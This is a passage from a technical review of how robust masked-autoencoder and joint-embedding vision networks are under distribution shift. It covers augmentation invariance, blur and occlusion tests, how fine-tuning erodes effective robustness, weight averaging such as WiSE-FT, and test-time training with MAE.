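Joint-embedding training teaches a network to ignore alterations chosen by its developers, such as horizontal flips, whereas MAE's loss does not. MAE's usual training also flips images at random, but it never compares an image with its mirror image. Shekhar and colleagues trained a diffusion model to reconstruct pictures from each network's features. Objects reconstructed from the joint-embedding networks' features faced either way, while those reconstructed from MAE's features always faced the same way as in the original. After fine-tuning, MAE's features no longer preserved the direction.

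The alterations matter a great deal in the older joint-embedding methods. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL, reports the following ImageNet accuracies in percent.

| Alterations | BYOL | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.5 | 67.9 |
| No colour changes | 63.4 | 45.7 |
| Cropping and colour changes | 70.7 | 64.2 |
| Cropping only | 59.4 | 40.3 |

Restoring the colour changes recovers most of the loss from cropping only, since they stop a network from matching two crops by colour alone.

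MAE's loss of only 0.9 points without augmentation is not directly comparable with the BYOL and SimCLR figures, because it was measured with full fine-tuning and theirs with linear probes. Under linear probing, removing all augmentation lowers MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 65.7%. Most of that loss comes from giving up random crops, since fixed-size crops alone are enough to reach 73.1%. MAE does not use colour changes, and adding them lowers its linear-probe accuracy to 71.9%.

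More recent work weakens the idea that joint embedding depends on chosen invariances. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) trained DINOv2 with the same alterations applied to every copy of an image, apart from the crop, but varied them between images. The network still saw varied images, but the loss no longer rewarded it for ignoring changes in colour or blur. Linear-probe accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with the usual training after pretraining on ImageNet, and 0.4 points lower after pretraining on 142 million images. With the larger set, even training with only crops and no rescaling reached 83.4%, compared with 84.4% for the full set of alterations.

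They conclude that the alterations help mainly by making the training set more varied. But in their measurements, the networks still learned a good deal of invariance. The average cosine similarity between altered copies of an image fell only from 0.69 to 0.64 when the copies shared their alterations, and to 0.56 with plain crops. The training settings also mattered. With settings tuned for large datasets, removing every alteration except rescaled crops lowered accuracy by 29 points when the network was pretrained on ImageNet, about as much as SimCLR lost.

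Invariance can also remove useful information. On six satellite and medical datasets, the version pretrained with plain crops beat the version pretrained with full augmentation on five, by up to 2.5 points. It was 4.8 points better on traffic signs but 3.2 points worse on logos. Moutakanni and colleagues did not test corruptions, renditions or sketches, so it is still unclear how much of joint-embedding networks' robustness to these comes from full augmentation.

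### Blur and occlusion

Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much the features of a fine-tuned MAE ViT-B change when they degrade its input. They took 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, averaged the network's patch features for the clean and degraded versions of each image, and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

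Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell from 89.8% at the mildest setting to 80.8% at the strongest, and the mean cosine similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.79. Even the strongest blur mixes only 11 × 11 pixels, an area smaller than one patch, so it removes fine texture but leaves most shapes recognizable. A network that depended mainly on fine texture should have lost more than 9 points of accuracy.

The average similarity combines two very different groups of images. At the strongest blur, it was about 0.92 for images that the network classified correctly and 0.29 for the rest. So the features of most images barely changed, while those of about a fifth changed drastically. The network classifies images using these same features, so a close link between similarity and accuracy is almost inevitable and doesn't explain why the network is robust.

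In the occlusion test, Shrivastava and colleagues ranked the patches by how much attention they received across all layers and hid the highest-ranked ones. Accuracy stayed high with half of the patches hidden, dropped sharply when more than 60% were hidden, and was still 60.8% with 90% hidden, which leaves only about 20 of the 196 patches. MAE's pretraining may help, because its encoder learned from images with only 49 visible patches. But they did not run the test on a supervised ViT, and they report no comparison with hiding patches at random, which would show whether the highest-ranked patches are especially important.

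The 2026 study also found that classes become easier to tell apart in the later layers of the pretrained MAE, but it again had no supervised network for comparison. The same is true of its ImageNet-C results, in which accuracy fell more steeply under noise than under other corruptions. In the matched ImageNet-C comparison by Kaiming He and colleagues, the supervised ViT-B made fewer errors than MAE. The 2026 study therefore shows that a fine-tuned MAE tolerates blur and missing patches well, but it gives no evidence that MAE tolerates them better than other networks do. The weak results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A show that stable features under blur do not guarantee good results on cartoons or unusual photographs.

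### Predicting the benchmark results

If masked networks rely more on texture and high frequencies, they should do relatively badly on noisy images, renditions and sketches. The evidence for this is strongest in frozen networks. In linear probes by Van Assel and colleagues, MAE lost more than twice as large a share of its accuracy under corruption as DINO did. Among fine-tuned ViT-Bs, DINO is only slightly ahead of MAE on sketches and level with it on renditions.

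The prediction fails at ViT-L. In the 55-model study, MAE's clearest gains over a supervised convolutional network of similar accuracy were on ImageNet-A, renditions and sketches, and it gained almost nothing on corruptions. Park and colleagues found the same attention patterns in three sizes of network up to ViT-B, but those patterns do not explain why MAE's robustness improves so much in larger networks. MAE's good results on satellite images and tissue slides fit a preference for local detail, but its results on other medical images do not.

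These are all correlations between networks that differ in many ways. To test whether a property causes robustness, researchers have to change only that property. Park and colleagues did this for attention range by restricting MoCo v3's attention to a small neighbourhood. As they had predicted, its linear-probe accuracy fell and its fine-tuned accuracy rose, but they did not test the restricted networks on shifted images.

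In *PixMIM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two changes to masked autoencoders under distribution shift. They removed the high frequencies from the pixels that the network has to predict, but left its input unfiltered. They also replaced MAE's random crops with gentler ones, which raised the share of the main object in the visible patches from 17% to 22%. They applied both changes to MAE and two of its variants, LSMAE and ConvMAE, and all three networks then relied more on shape. The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives the error.

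| Network | ImageNet | C (error) | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 83.3 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| MAE with PixMIM | 83.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 35.9 |
| LSMAE | 83.2 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 50.3 | 36.2 |
| LSMAE with PixMIM | 83.6 | 48.0 | 36.1 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| ConvMAE | 84.6 | 45.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 41.1 |
| ConvMAE with PixMIM | 85.0 | 45.3 | 52.5 | 55.3 | 41.8 |

Every score improves, but there is little sign of effective robustness. For LSMAE and ConvMAE, the 0.4-point gain on ImageNet predicts gains of about 1 point each on renditions and sketches and at least 3 on ImageNet-A. The actual gains are no larger. Plain MAE gains more than predicted. However, its baseline scores on the shifted sets are identical to those Kaiming He and colleagues published for a network pretrained for longer, and the unmodified MAE ViT-B in the 55-model study scored slightly higher than the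 PixMIM version on both renditions and sketches. The robustness test also combines the new target with the new crops, so it cannot show which of them helped.

Relying more on shape does not always make a network more robust. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) cites an augmentation that increased networks' reliance on shape but not their robustness to common corruptions.

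## What fine-tuning does to robustness

Fine-tuning makes networks with different pretraining more alike, so it may also remove differences in their robustness. Most studies of this question use supervised networks or CLIP, whose features work with a simple classifier even before fine-tuning. Masked autoencoders depend much more on fine-tuning, so they may have less robustness to lose.

### Effective robustness over the course of fine-tuning

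Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pretrained networks, effective robustness rose at first, then faded as training converged. Networks that started from random weights had little of it throughout.

Accuracy under shift kept improving while effective robustness faded. Their baseline for ImageNetV2 is

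$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ImageNetV2}) = 0.9225\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{ImageNet}) - 0.4896.$$

Suppose a network scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on ImageNetV2 halfway through fine-tuning, and 80% and 69% at the end. The line predicts ImageNetV2 accuracies of 57.2% and 68.8%, so effective robustness falls from 2.8 points to 0.2 even though ImageNetV2 accuracy rises by 9 points. Stopping when effective robustness peaks would give a less accurate classifier on both test sets.

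None of the networks in the study had generative pretraining. Most were BiT networks, large convolutional networks pretrained on labels from ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or JFT. The study also included six older convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet's labels, and CLIP as a comparison. It therefore does not show whether a masked autoencoder's robustness would rise and fall in the same way.

Effective robustness did not always fade completely. The largest BiT network, pretrained on JFT, lost all of it on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets gave higher peak effective robustness. Additional training on ordinary ImageNet, between pretraining on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, lowered the peak by about 1 point.

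At its peak, the best network also made unusual predictions. It correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet test images that every standard model got wrong, or about 10% of them. By the end of fine-tuning, its pattern of errors was much like that of the standard models.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve the robustness, but none worked. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not preserve any more of the effective robustness, so maintaining accuracy on the pretraining task is evidently not enough. Their results did not depend on whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer, which suggests that changes to the features are not the only cause of the loss.

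### Feature distortion

Changes to the features are the main concern of Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analyse a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = v^\top B x$, in which $B$ computes the features and the head $v$ combines them into a prediction. Fine-tuning can go wrong as follows:

1. Pretraining produces a good feature layer $B_0$, and the developer attaches a new head with random or zero weights.
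2. The training images vary in some directions and not in others, as in the analysis by Cohen-Wang and colleagues.
3. Gradient descent changes the features only along the directions that occur in training. Elsewhere they keep their pretrained values.
4. The head adapts to the changed features. When a test image extends in a new direction, the head applies the wrong weights to features that have not changed.

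For example, let the correct output be $y = 0.6x_1 + 0.45x_2$, and let $x_2$ be zero in every training image. Pretraining supplies one feature, $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$. Multiplying this feature by 0.75 gives the correct output for any image.

Linear probing keeps the feature and finds the head $v = 0.75$. Full fine-tuning starts with $v = 0$ and also changes the feature's weight on $x_1$, which can be called $b$. For a training image with $x_1 = 1$, the remaining error is $e = 0.6 - vb$, and gradient descent in very small steps gives

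$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2eb, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2ev, \qquad \text{so}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\left(b^2 - v^2\right) = 0.$$

The difference $b^2 - v^2$ therefore stays at its starting value of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Training ends when $vb = 0.6$, and the two conditions together give $b = 1$ and $v = 0.6$.

| Method | Head | Feature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.75 | $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ | $0.6x_1 + 0.45x_2$ |
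| Full fine-tuning | 0.60 | $1.0x_1 + 0.6x_2$ | $0.6x_1 + 0.36x_2$ |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 0.75 | $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ | $0.6x_1 + 0.45x_2$ |

All three classifiers fit the training images exactly, but the fine-tuned one gives $x_2$ only 80% of the correct weight. Stopping early would not help, because the head grows from 0 to 0.6 during training and never reaches the 0.75 that $x_2$ requires.

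The last row shows Kumar and colleagues' proposed remedy, which is to fit the head with the features frozen and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the error is already zero when fine-tuning begins, so nothing changes. In real networks the features still change, but less, because the head no longer has to change much.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the pretrained features are good enough, fine-tuning from a random or zero head has some error on inputs outside the directions covered by the training data at every point in training. As the features approach perfection, the error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. With imperfect features, fine-tuning does better in distribution because it can improve them. The proofs cover linear networks trained on squared error and assume the shifted images contain directions absent from the training set.

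They tested these predictions on ten distribution shifts, using networks pretrained with CLIP or versions of MoCo. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ImageNet rows are for a CLIP ViT-B, and their last-column scores on the four variants are as listed in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023).

| Test set | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
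|---|---|---|---|
| Average, in distribution | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average, ten shifted sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |

Full fine-tuning is 2 points more accurate than linear probing on ImageNet but 18 points less accurate on renditions. It is still more accurate on ImageNetV2, where the photographs closely resemble the training images. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted images narrowed the average gap, but fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

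How much robustness fine-tuning removes depends on the details. Xiao and colleagues report 64.0% accuracy on renditions for a fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B, nearly 12 points higher than the figure in the table.

The measured feature changes support only part of the theory. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The linear model also predicts more movement for in-distribution images, but with a much larger gap, because features in new directions should not move at all. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001.

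Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can outperform linear probing under distribution shift when the pretrained features are weaker, as it did when they replaced MoCo v2 with the older MoCo v1. This exception matters for masked autoencoders because their frozen features are hard for a linear classifier to use.

### Large losses and no losses

The largest losses on record come from networks pretrained on the largest datasets. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned networks on one of eight altered versions of ImageNet and tested them on the other seven, repeating this for each of the eight. If $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on test set $j$ after fine-tuning on set $i$, and $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ the accuracy before, their score is

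$$\mathrm{mRI} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right).$$

It is simply the average change in accuracy on shifted images, in percentage points. These are the results for ViT-B:

| Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet-1K | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21K | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
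| CLIP, 400 million images | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 |
| CLIP, 2 billion images (LAION-2B) | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |

Before fine-tuning on the benchmark, the network pretrained on LAION-2B was much more accurate on renditions and sketches than the one pretrained on ImageNet-1K. After fine-tuning, it was less accurate than the other network on average across the shifted sets.

Feature distortion from an untrained head can hardly explain this, because every network in the table had already learned to classify ImageNet and so started with a trained head. Consistent with this, refitting the head before fine-tuning made almost no difference to the CLIP networks.

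Training settings explain much more. The scores in the table come from stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. Switching to AdamW, another common optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.00001 improved the LAION-2B network's score from −38.1 to −4.8, eliminating seven-eighths of the loss. The two CLIP networks were still the least robust of the ViT-Bs, so pretraining continued to matter.

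The size of the fine-tuning set also matters. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B network on small subsets of ImageNet, its accuracy fell both on ordinary ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Some of the altered test sets contain only a few thousand images, whereas most of the MAE results on ImageNet variants come from models fine-tuned on all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

Among CLIP networks of the same size, the loss grew with the pretraining set, from 7.3 points with 100 million images to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with 2 billion. The supervised networks did not collapse in this way. The main comparisons include no masked autoencoder, so they do not show whether pixel prediction on billions of images leads to the same problem.

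In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found that full fine-tuning did best under shift. They compared it with linear probing and five methods that train few weights, such as LoRA, which learns a small correction to the attention layers, and BitFit, which changes only the bias terms. They started with a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels, trained it on one DomainNet style at a time, and tested it on the other styles.

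Accuracy on the other styles rose early in training, levelled off, and declined slightly after convergence. Full fine-tuning reached about 73% and linear probing about 61%, while the five parameter-efficient methods performed similarly to one another. Kumar and colleagues had found that probing did better than fine-tuning on DomainNet, at 79.7% compared with 55.5%, but they used a ResNet-50 and only about 20,000 training images.

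The two DomainNet results suggest that the better method depends on the pretrained network and the fine-tuning data. The accuracy levels are not comparable with those from other studies. In the 1,330-model study, a ViT-B with the same kind of pretraining averaged only 47% on held-out styles after training on the other five, so Li and colleagues probably used an easier version of the task or a different score. They also did not adjust for in-distribution accuracy, so a plateau in accuracy under shift is compatible with the fading effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues observed.

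### Why masked autoencoders are a special case

MAE's ViT-L reaches 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, 81.0% with one trainable block, and 84.9% with all 24 blocks trainable. Training only the half of the last block that processes each token separately gives 79.1%, so about half of the total gain comes from retraining a small part at the end of the network.

Fine-tuning thus forms much of the class information that MAE's final classifier uses. By contrast, the CLIP ViT-B in the table above scored only 2 points higher on ImageNet with full fine-tuning than with probing. The frozen CLIP network already supports an accurate classifier that also works on drawings, and fine-tuning can damage that classifier. MAE's frozen features support no such classifier, and at ViT-B they showed little effective robustness in the linear probes described earlier.

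However, the frozen layers must already distinguish the classes in some form, because fine-tuning only half a block above them could not otherwise raise accuracy so much. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise found class-level structure in the pretrained encoder before any labelled training. Fine-tuning seems to make this structure easier to use, but it may also damage parts that would have helped on shifted images.

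The distortion theory leaves the outcome for MAE uncertain. It predicts a clear advantage for probing only if a good linear head exists for the frozen features, and MAE has no such head. The MoCo v1 result suggests that without one, fine-tuning may help under distribution shift as well.

*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares fully fine-tuning an MAE ViT-L on ImageNet with freezing it and training an entire ViT-B on top as the head. The large head matters because MAE features usually do poorly with a linear classifier. Averaged over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, accuracy was 34.4% after full fine-tuning and 32.1% with the frozen encoder. Full fine-tuning was 10 points better on defocus blur and about 5 points better on each kind of noise, but 3 points worse on glass blur.

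Gandelsman and colleagues report that the frozen version beat a fine-tuned network with a linear head on ImageNet when neither used heavy augmentation, so it was not held back by low ordinary accuracy. For corruptions, at least, there is no sign that fine-tuning destroyed robustness that the frozen MAE had. The larger fine-tuned MAE networks also kept some effective robustness on renditions and sketches. Comparing frozen and fine-tuned versions on those two sets, with an equally flexible head, would better test whether fine-tuning destroys robustness.

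### A comparison on camera-trap photographs

In a 2023 Stanford course project, *Do Objectives Matter OOD?*, Tang compared masked and joint-embedding pretraining before and after fine-tuning. Tang adapted nine joint-embedding networks (DINO or MoCo v3) and five masked ones (MAE, BEiT v2 or SimMIM) to iWildCam by linear probing or full fine-tuning, then tested them on photographs from new cameras.

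With linear probing, the joint-embedding networks did better on both the old and the new cameras. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the masked networks and lowered those of the joint-embedding networks. Tang concludes that fine-tuning largely closes the gap in effective robustness but makes the joint-embedding networks somewhat less accurate. This fits the idea that fine-tuning can do more damage to a network whose features are already usable without it.

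The evidence for the smaller gap is weak, because Tang measures effective robustness by the slope of a line through each group of networks, which does not show whether a group lies above a common baseline. These are the slopes:

| Adaptation and score | Joint embedding | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing, accuracy | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Linear probing, F1 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Full fine-tuning, accuracy | 1.87 | 1.41 |
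| Full fine-tuning, F1 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

After fine-tuning, the joint-embedding group has the steeper slope for accuracy, but the masked group has the steeper slope for F1. The masked group's line is fitted to only five networks.

Tang used the benchmark's same default settings for every network, without tuning them. These settings may suit some networks badly, given how much the CLIP losses depended on settings. The networks were also meant to have learned from ImageNet alone, but BEiT v2's prediction targets come from CLIP.

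Tang also found that fine-tuning shortened attention distances, especially in MAE. Tang suggested that more local attention may explain the higher effective robustness, but did not test this by changing the attention range directly.

### Staying close to the pretrained network

If fine-tuning damages a robust network, one remedy is to go only part of the way. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes CLIP as usual and then averages its weights with the original ones:

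$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_1$ are the weights afterwards, and $\alpha$ is often 0.5. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a network with poor accuracy.

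Xiao and colleagues propose a different remedy that uses masked images. Their concern is that a fine-tuned network may learn to recognize a butterfly by the flowers around it. In each training step, their method does the following:

1. It estimates which patches contribute most to the label, usually those showing the main object.
2. It replaces these patches with patches from the same positions in another training image. The flowers remain, but the butterfly is mostly gone.
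3. It passes the altered image through both the network in training and the original CLIP network, and penalizes differences between their features.
4. It trains on the label of the unaltered image as usual.

If $x$ is the original image with label $y$, $x'$ the altered image, $f$ the network in training, $g$ its head and $\hat f$ the original network, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big) + 30\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}\big(\hat f(x'),\,f(x')\big).$$

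A network that predicts "butterfly" from the flowers alone will differ from the original network on $x'$, unless the original makes the same mistake. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of a CLIP ViT-B/32 (which uses 32-pixel patches) on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 63.4 | 48.7 |
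| Full fine-tuning | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| Matching CLIP's features, unaltered images | 76.9 | 51.3 |
| Matching CLIP's features, object removed | 77.7 | 51.9 |
| Matching CLIP's features, object replaced | 77.5 | 53.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping the features close to CLIP's. Doing this on unaltered images adds 7.1 points of accuracy under distribution shift, and replacing the object adds another 1.8. Removing patches at random, as MAE does in pretraining, gave 51.2% accuracy, no better than leaving the image whole. Xiao and colleagues had expected random masking to be less useful because it leaves both the object and its background partly visible. WiSE-FT was slightly better on renditions and sketches, and the masking method was slightly better on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

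Later methods have improved little on weight averaging. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares them on a larger CLIP network and four shifted sets. Full fine-tuning lowers average accuracy on those sets from 72.0% to 65.2%, while weight averaging (WiSE-FT) raises it to 75.8%. The paper's own method reaches 76.0%, and the best method listed reaches 76.2%. In the benchmark of Hwang and colleagues, however, averaging only reduced the LAION-2B network's loss from 38.1 points to 21.6, less than changing the optimizer and learning rate did.

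All of these results are for CLIP, and the methods do not carry over directly to MAE. WiSE-FT interpolates between two working classifiers, which is possible because CLIP can classify images before fine-tuning. For networks without this ability, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* interpolates between a linearly probed network and one that was first probed and then fine-tuned. With MAE, the linearly probed network would be a fairly weak classifier. The method of Xiao and colleagues also depends on the original features being worth copying, and MAE's features may not separate an object from its background well enough before fine-tuning.

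A method that lets the reference point move might suit MAE better. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros et al., 2025) builds on Mixout, which randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values during fine-tuning. GMixout, the new version, resets them to a running average of their values so far. Across five benchmarks, it did better than Mixout and Model Soups, which average several fine-tuned networks.

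### Training on the test image

MAE offers one remedy that most other pretraining does not. Its reconstruction task needs no labels, so a network can continue to train on it after deployment, using the very image that it has to classify. Gandelsman and colleagues call this test-time training with masked autoencoders, or TTT-MAE. Before deployment, they freeze an MAE ViT-L encoder and train a ViT-B on top of it as the classification head. For each test image, the procedure is then:

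1. Start from the pretrained encoder $f_0$ and decoder $g_0$.
2. Make 128 copies of the test image and hide a different random 75% of the patches in each.
3. Reconstruct the hidden patches and adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error. Repeat this for 20 steps, with new masks each time.
4. Pass the complete image through the adjusted encoder $f_x$ and the unchanged head $h$, and take $h(f_x(x))$ as the prediction.
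5. Discard the adjusted weights and return to $f_0$ and $g_0$ for the next image.

The encoder has to stay frozen during the labelled training, so a developer who uses this method has to give up ordinary fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning would specialize the encoder for recognition, and training it on reconstruction at test time would then reverse this and destroy features the head relies on. Training the encoder on both tasks at once might avoid the conflict, but Gandelsman and colleagues could not get this to perform as well.

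The table gives accuracy in percent. The ImageNet-C scores are for the highest severity.

| Test set | Frozen encoder | With test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, average | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 31.6 | 50.7 |
| Glass blur | 18.4 | 36.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 17.4 | 30.5 |
| Contrast | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Brightness | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.3 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 31.3 | 38.9 |

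Test-time training improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions and beat the fully fine-tuned network by almost 9 points on average. It raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.2 points on gender classification of American school portraits, where the shift came from changes over a century.

TTT-MAE's absolute scores on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are low. Kaiming He and colleagues reached 57.1% and 59.9% with a fully fine-tuned MAE ViT-L and no test-time training. They pretrained for twice as long and fine-tuned with heavy augmentation, which Gandelsman and colleagues avoided because some of it resembles the ImageNet-C corruptions. TTT-MAE clearly improves on its own baseline, but these results do not show that it beats a well-tuned ordinary classifier on natural shifts.

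It is also slow, since classifying each image takes 2,560 reconstructions (20 steps with 128 masked copies each). With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy was still rising after 20 steps, but with AdamW it eventually fell. That would be a problem in practice because there is no way to tell from a single unlabelled image when to stop.

Gandelsman and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model. A fixed network relies entirely on the training data, which do not represent the new images, while a network trained on the test image alone would have far too little data. Test-time training is a compromise. In the model, PCA replaces the autoencoder, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training data is mixed with information from the corrupted test image $\tilde x$:

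$$M(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\tilde x\,\tilde x^\top .$$

The prediction uses the leading direction of $M(\alpha)$. Some $\alpha$ above zero provably gives a lower average error than $\alpha = 0$, where the prediction ignores the test image.

The proof assumes that the correct output depends only on the direction in which the images vary most. The paper calls this assumption mild, but Balestriero and LeCun dispute it for photographs. The proof also covers only corruptions that rotate or reflect the data, which excludes a change from photographs to cartoons.

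More recent work has changed what the network predicts at test time. In continual adaptation, a network keeps learning from a stream of changing images instead of resetting after each one, so errors can build up. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), Continual-MAE hides the patches where the network's uncertainty is highest and reconstructs the directions of their edges rather than their pixels. This reduces the risk that the network adapts to the noise in a corrupted image. The survey adds that such hand-designed targets limit what the network can learn. For video, *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) replaces reconstructing the current frame with predicting the next one.
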